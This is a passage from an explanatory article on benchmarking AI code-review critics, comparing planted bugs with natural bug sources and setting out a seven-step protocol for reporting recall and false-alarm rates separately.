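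The CriticGPT study shows more clearly how the two kinds of score can disagree. Without the search step, CriticGPT missed far fewer planted bugs than ChatGPT did, but it could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT on natural ones. The measures differ, since the first concerns a particular bug and the second concerns all the serious problems in an answer. Still, a developer who looked only at planted bugs would have chosen CriticGPT without seeing this weakness. Such reversals are most likely when a critic was trained on the same kind of planted bugs used in the test. The ranking should be more stable for critics that have never trained on them.

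### Bugs that were there before the planting

Planting a bug provides ground truth for that bug only, and the program may contain others. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* checked a sample of repairs that passed the tests but changed more code than seemed necessary. In 1.9% of them, the extra edits fixed a real bug that the reference solution had left in place, and the scoring had penalized the models for fixing it. The share is small, but most of the programs are short exercises with carefully written tests, and a large project is likely to have many more existing bugs.

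Even a control labeled "correct" may be wrong. All twelve models Mahmud tested misjudged one module, and inspection showed that the cause was a mismatch between the specification and the reference module, both of which the evaluator had assumed were right.

Planting also lets researchers set the number of bugs in a file, which would be very hard with natural bugs. *Beyond Single Bugs* describes C files with one, three, five or nine planted security flaws. Llama 3.3 70B found 94.4% of the flaws in files with one and 46.4% in files with nine. In Python, its recall rose instead, from 51.1% to 59.4%. But a model planted the flaws by rewriting the code, and if it sometimes left out a few of the nine, part of the drop in C is label error. The results need some caution in any case, because the published figures for another model, Mistral, are identical in C and Python to the last digit.

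### Choosing a source of bugs

The table compares planting with the three natural sources. Each has a weakness that another source can partly make up for.

| | Planted bugs | Bug-fix history | Failing tests on agent patches | Flaws people found in model outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label certainty | High if a test confirms that the edit changes behaviour | Varies from poor in older function datasets to good in carefully filtered sets | High that the test failed, lower that the patch is at fault | Depends on the labeller's skill and time |
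| Realism | Depends on the planting method | Real mistakes, mostly human | Real model mistakes on benchmark tasks | Real model mistakes in ordinary use, mostly the noticeable ones |
| Prior exposure | The bug is new, but the surrounding code may be familiar | High for public projects | The patch is new, but the issue and fix are often public | Low if the outputs stay private |
| Unlisted bugs | Any that the code already had | Any that nobody has reported and fixed | Any that the tests don't reach | Any that the labellers overlooked |
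| Cost | Low with a program, higher by hand | High for tracing and checking | Low for the verdict, high for describing the cause | High, since people must read every output |

An evaluator can use planted and natural bugs together and still keep the comparison fair:

1. Collect natural bugs from the kind of code that the critic will review. For a critic of agent-written code, these should include failed agent patches.
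2. Repair each bug to make a fixed companion, then plant a different bug in a copy of the companion. Each change now exists in three versions: with the natural bug, with no known bug, and with the planted bug. The diffs will be about the same size, which avoids the main confusion in Kumar and colleagues' study.
3. Run a test for each bug. It should fail on the version with that bug and pass on the companion.
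4. Record who or what planted each bug and by what method. If a critic helped to select the bugs, leave it out of the ranking.
5. Show the critic each version in a separate session, with the same instructions and the same limit on findings. The same judge should match the findings to the root cause of each bug.
6. Have somebody check a sample of the unmatched findings in all three versions, since any of them may contain an old bug.
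7. Report recall on natural bugs, recall on planted bugs and the false-alarm rate on the companions as three separate figures, with the number of cases behind each.

Averaging the two recall figures would hide the difference between them, and the result would depend on the ratio of planted to natural samples. Kumar and colleagues also report a combined F1 of 0.365 for Haiku on 100 planted and 50 natural samples. With 50 planted and 100 natural samples, the same critic would have scored less than 0.2.

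The evaluator should use the natural bugs, after correcting for label errors, to estimate the critic's recall in daily work. Planted bugs are better for finding out what the critic can't do, because the evaluator can create 100 missing checks and 100 wrong comparisons, while the natural set might have three of each. If a new version of the critic improves only on planted bugs, it may have learned to recognise the planting method. The evaluator can test this by planting bugs in a different way.
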